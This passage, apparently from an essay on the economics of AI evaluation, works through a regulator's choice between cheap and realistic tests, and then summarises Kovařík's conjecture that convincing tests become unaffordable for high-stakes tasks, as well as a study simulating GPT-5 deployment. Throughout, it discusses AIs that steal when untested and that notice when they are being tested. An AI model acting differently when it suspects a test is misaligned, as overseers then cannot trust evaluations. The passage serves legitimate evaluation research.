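A regulator with a limited budget may have to choose between many cheap tests and fewer good ones. Suppose a basic test costs 7 and catches 70% of thieving AIs, while a more realistic one costs 12 and catches 90%. Honest AIs pass both, and the regulator commits to testing at random, just often enough to keep Bobble honest.

| Fine for failing | Basic test: share of deals tested | Basic test: outlay per deal | Realistic test: share of deals tested | Realistic test: outlay per deal |
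|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not enough at any rate | – | 93% | 11.11 |
| 50 | 89% | 6.25 | 69% | 8.33 |
| 100 | 71% | 5.00 | 56% | 6.67 |

Without a fine, the regulator has to buy the more accurate, realistic test, because no amount of basic testing deters theft. With a fine of 50 or more, the basic test deters theft at a lower cost. When both tests are accurate enough to deter theft, the cheaper one is the test with the lower ratio of price to accuracy, which is 10 for the basic test and 13.33 for the realistic test.

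Realism also affects whether Alice would buy the test herself. If the test has accuracy a and costs her c, she trades only if c is at most 20a, and Bobble then defects with probability c/(100a). She would pay up to 18 for the realistic test, and at its price of 12, Bobble would defect 13% of the time. If greater realism raised the price to 30, she would stop buying the test, and the regulator would have to cover at least 12 of the price before she would trade again.

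#### What a convincing test costs

The cost of making a test realistic depends on the task. Vojta Kovařík's *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* (2026) compares tests at both ends of the range. Asking an AI a hypothetical question takes about a minute of somebody's time, and running it on an existing set of test problems might cost a few hundred dollars. Imitating the internal work of a leading AI company would cost an outsider an immense amount, because it would require a large body of mutually consistent documents, data and correspondence.

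Kovařík's central conjecture, for which he has no formal proof, is that tests tend to become unaffordable for the tasks where failure would do the most harm, since important work requires a lot of real information. In the running example, if all the payoffs in Alice's game doubled, the most she would pay for an evaluation would double too. If the price of a convincing test grew faster than that, evaluation would support small deals but not large ones, unless a third party paid the difference.

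One reader objected that an evaluator could build a fake setting piece by piece and rewind the AI whenever it noticed a mistake. Kovařík replied that for complex tasks the evaluator would have to rewind constantly, and would probably end up building much of the setting in detail anyway.

He thinks the most promising way to reduce the cost is to build tests from real work. An AI company that already uses its models for research can test them on that research much more cheaply than an outsider could. If every real use came with N tests that the AI couldn't distinguish from it, the odds would be about N to 1 that a test caught the AI before it did any harm. But the evaluator still has to cut the test off from real consequences without leaving signs that it has, which is harder for complicated tasks.

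*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports some success with a related approach. It simulated real use for four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series and compared the results with the models' behavior after release. The simulations gave informative estimates of how often the models misbehaved. The rate at which the models showed signs of suspecting a test was also much closer to the rate in real use than it was in traditional evaluations. Making the simulated tools realistic remained a central difficulty.

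This suggests that a regulator could gain more from access to a company's real work than from a larger testing budget. Requiring Bobble to open its records to an outside tester might improve accuracy more than paying the tester to invent records, although Bobble would then have more influence over what the tester saw.

The expense also recurs. *The Argument* points out that published tests gradually lose their value, because descriptions of them become part of the data that developers use to train later models. It suggests that evaluations are more promising when the evaluated party wants to pass and helps to carry them out, as Bobble could by making its AI easier to examine. It is still unclear whether such cooperation can be made reliable. The conjecture about costs is also unproven. It would be wrong if someone found a cheap way to generate convincing settings for complex tasks, and accurate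 evaluations could then remain affordable even for very large deals.
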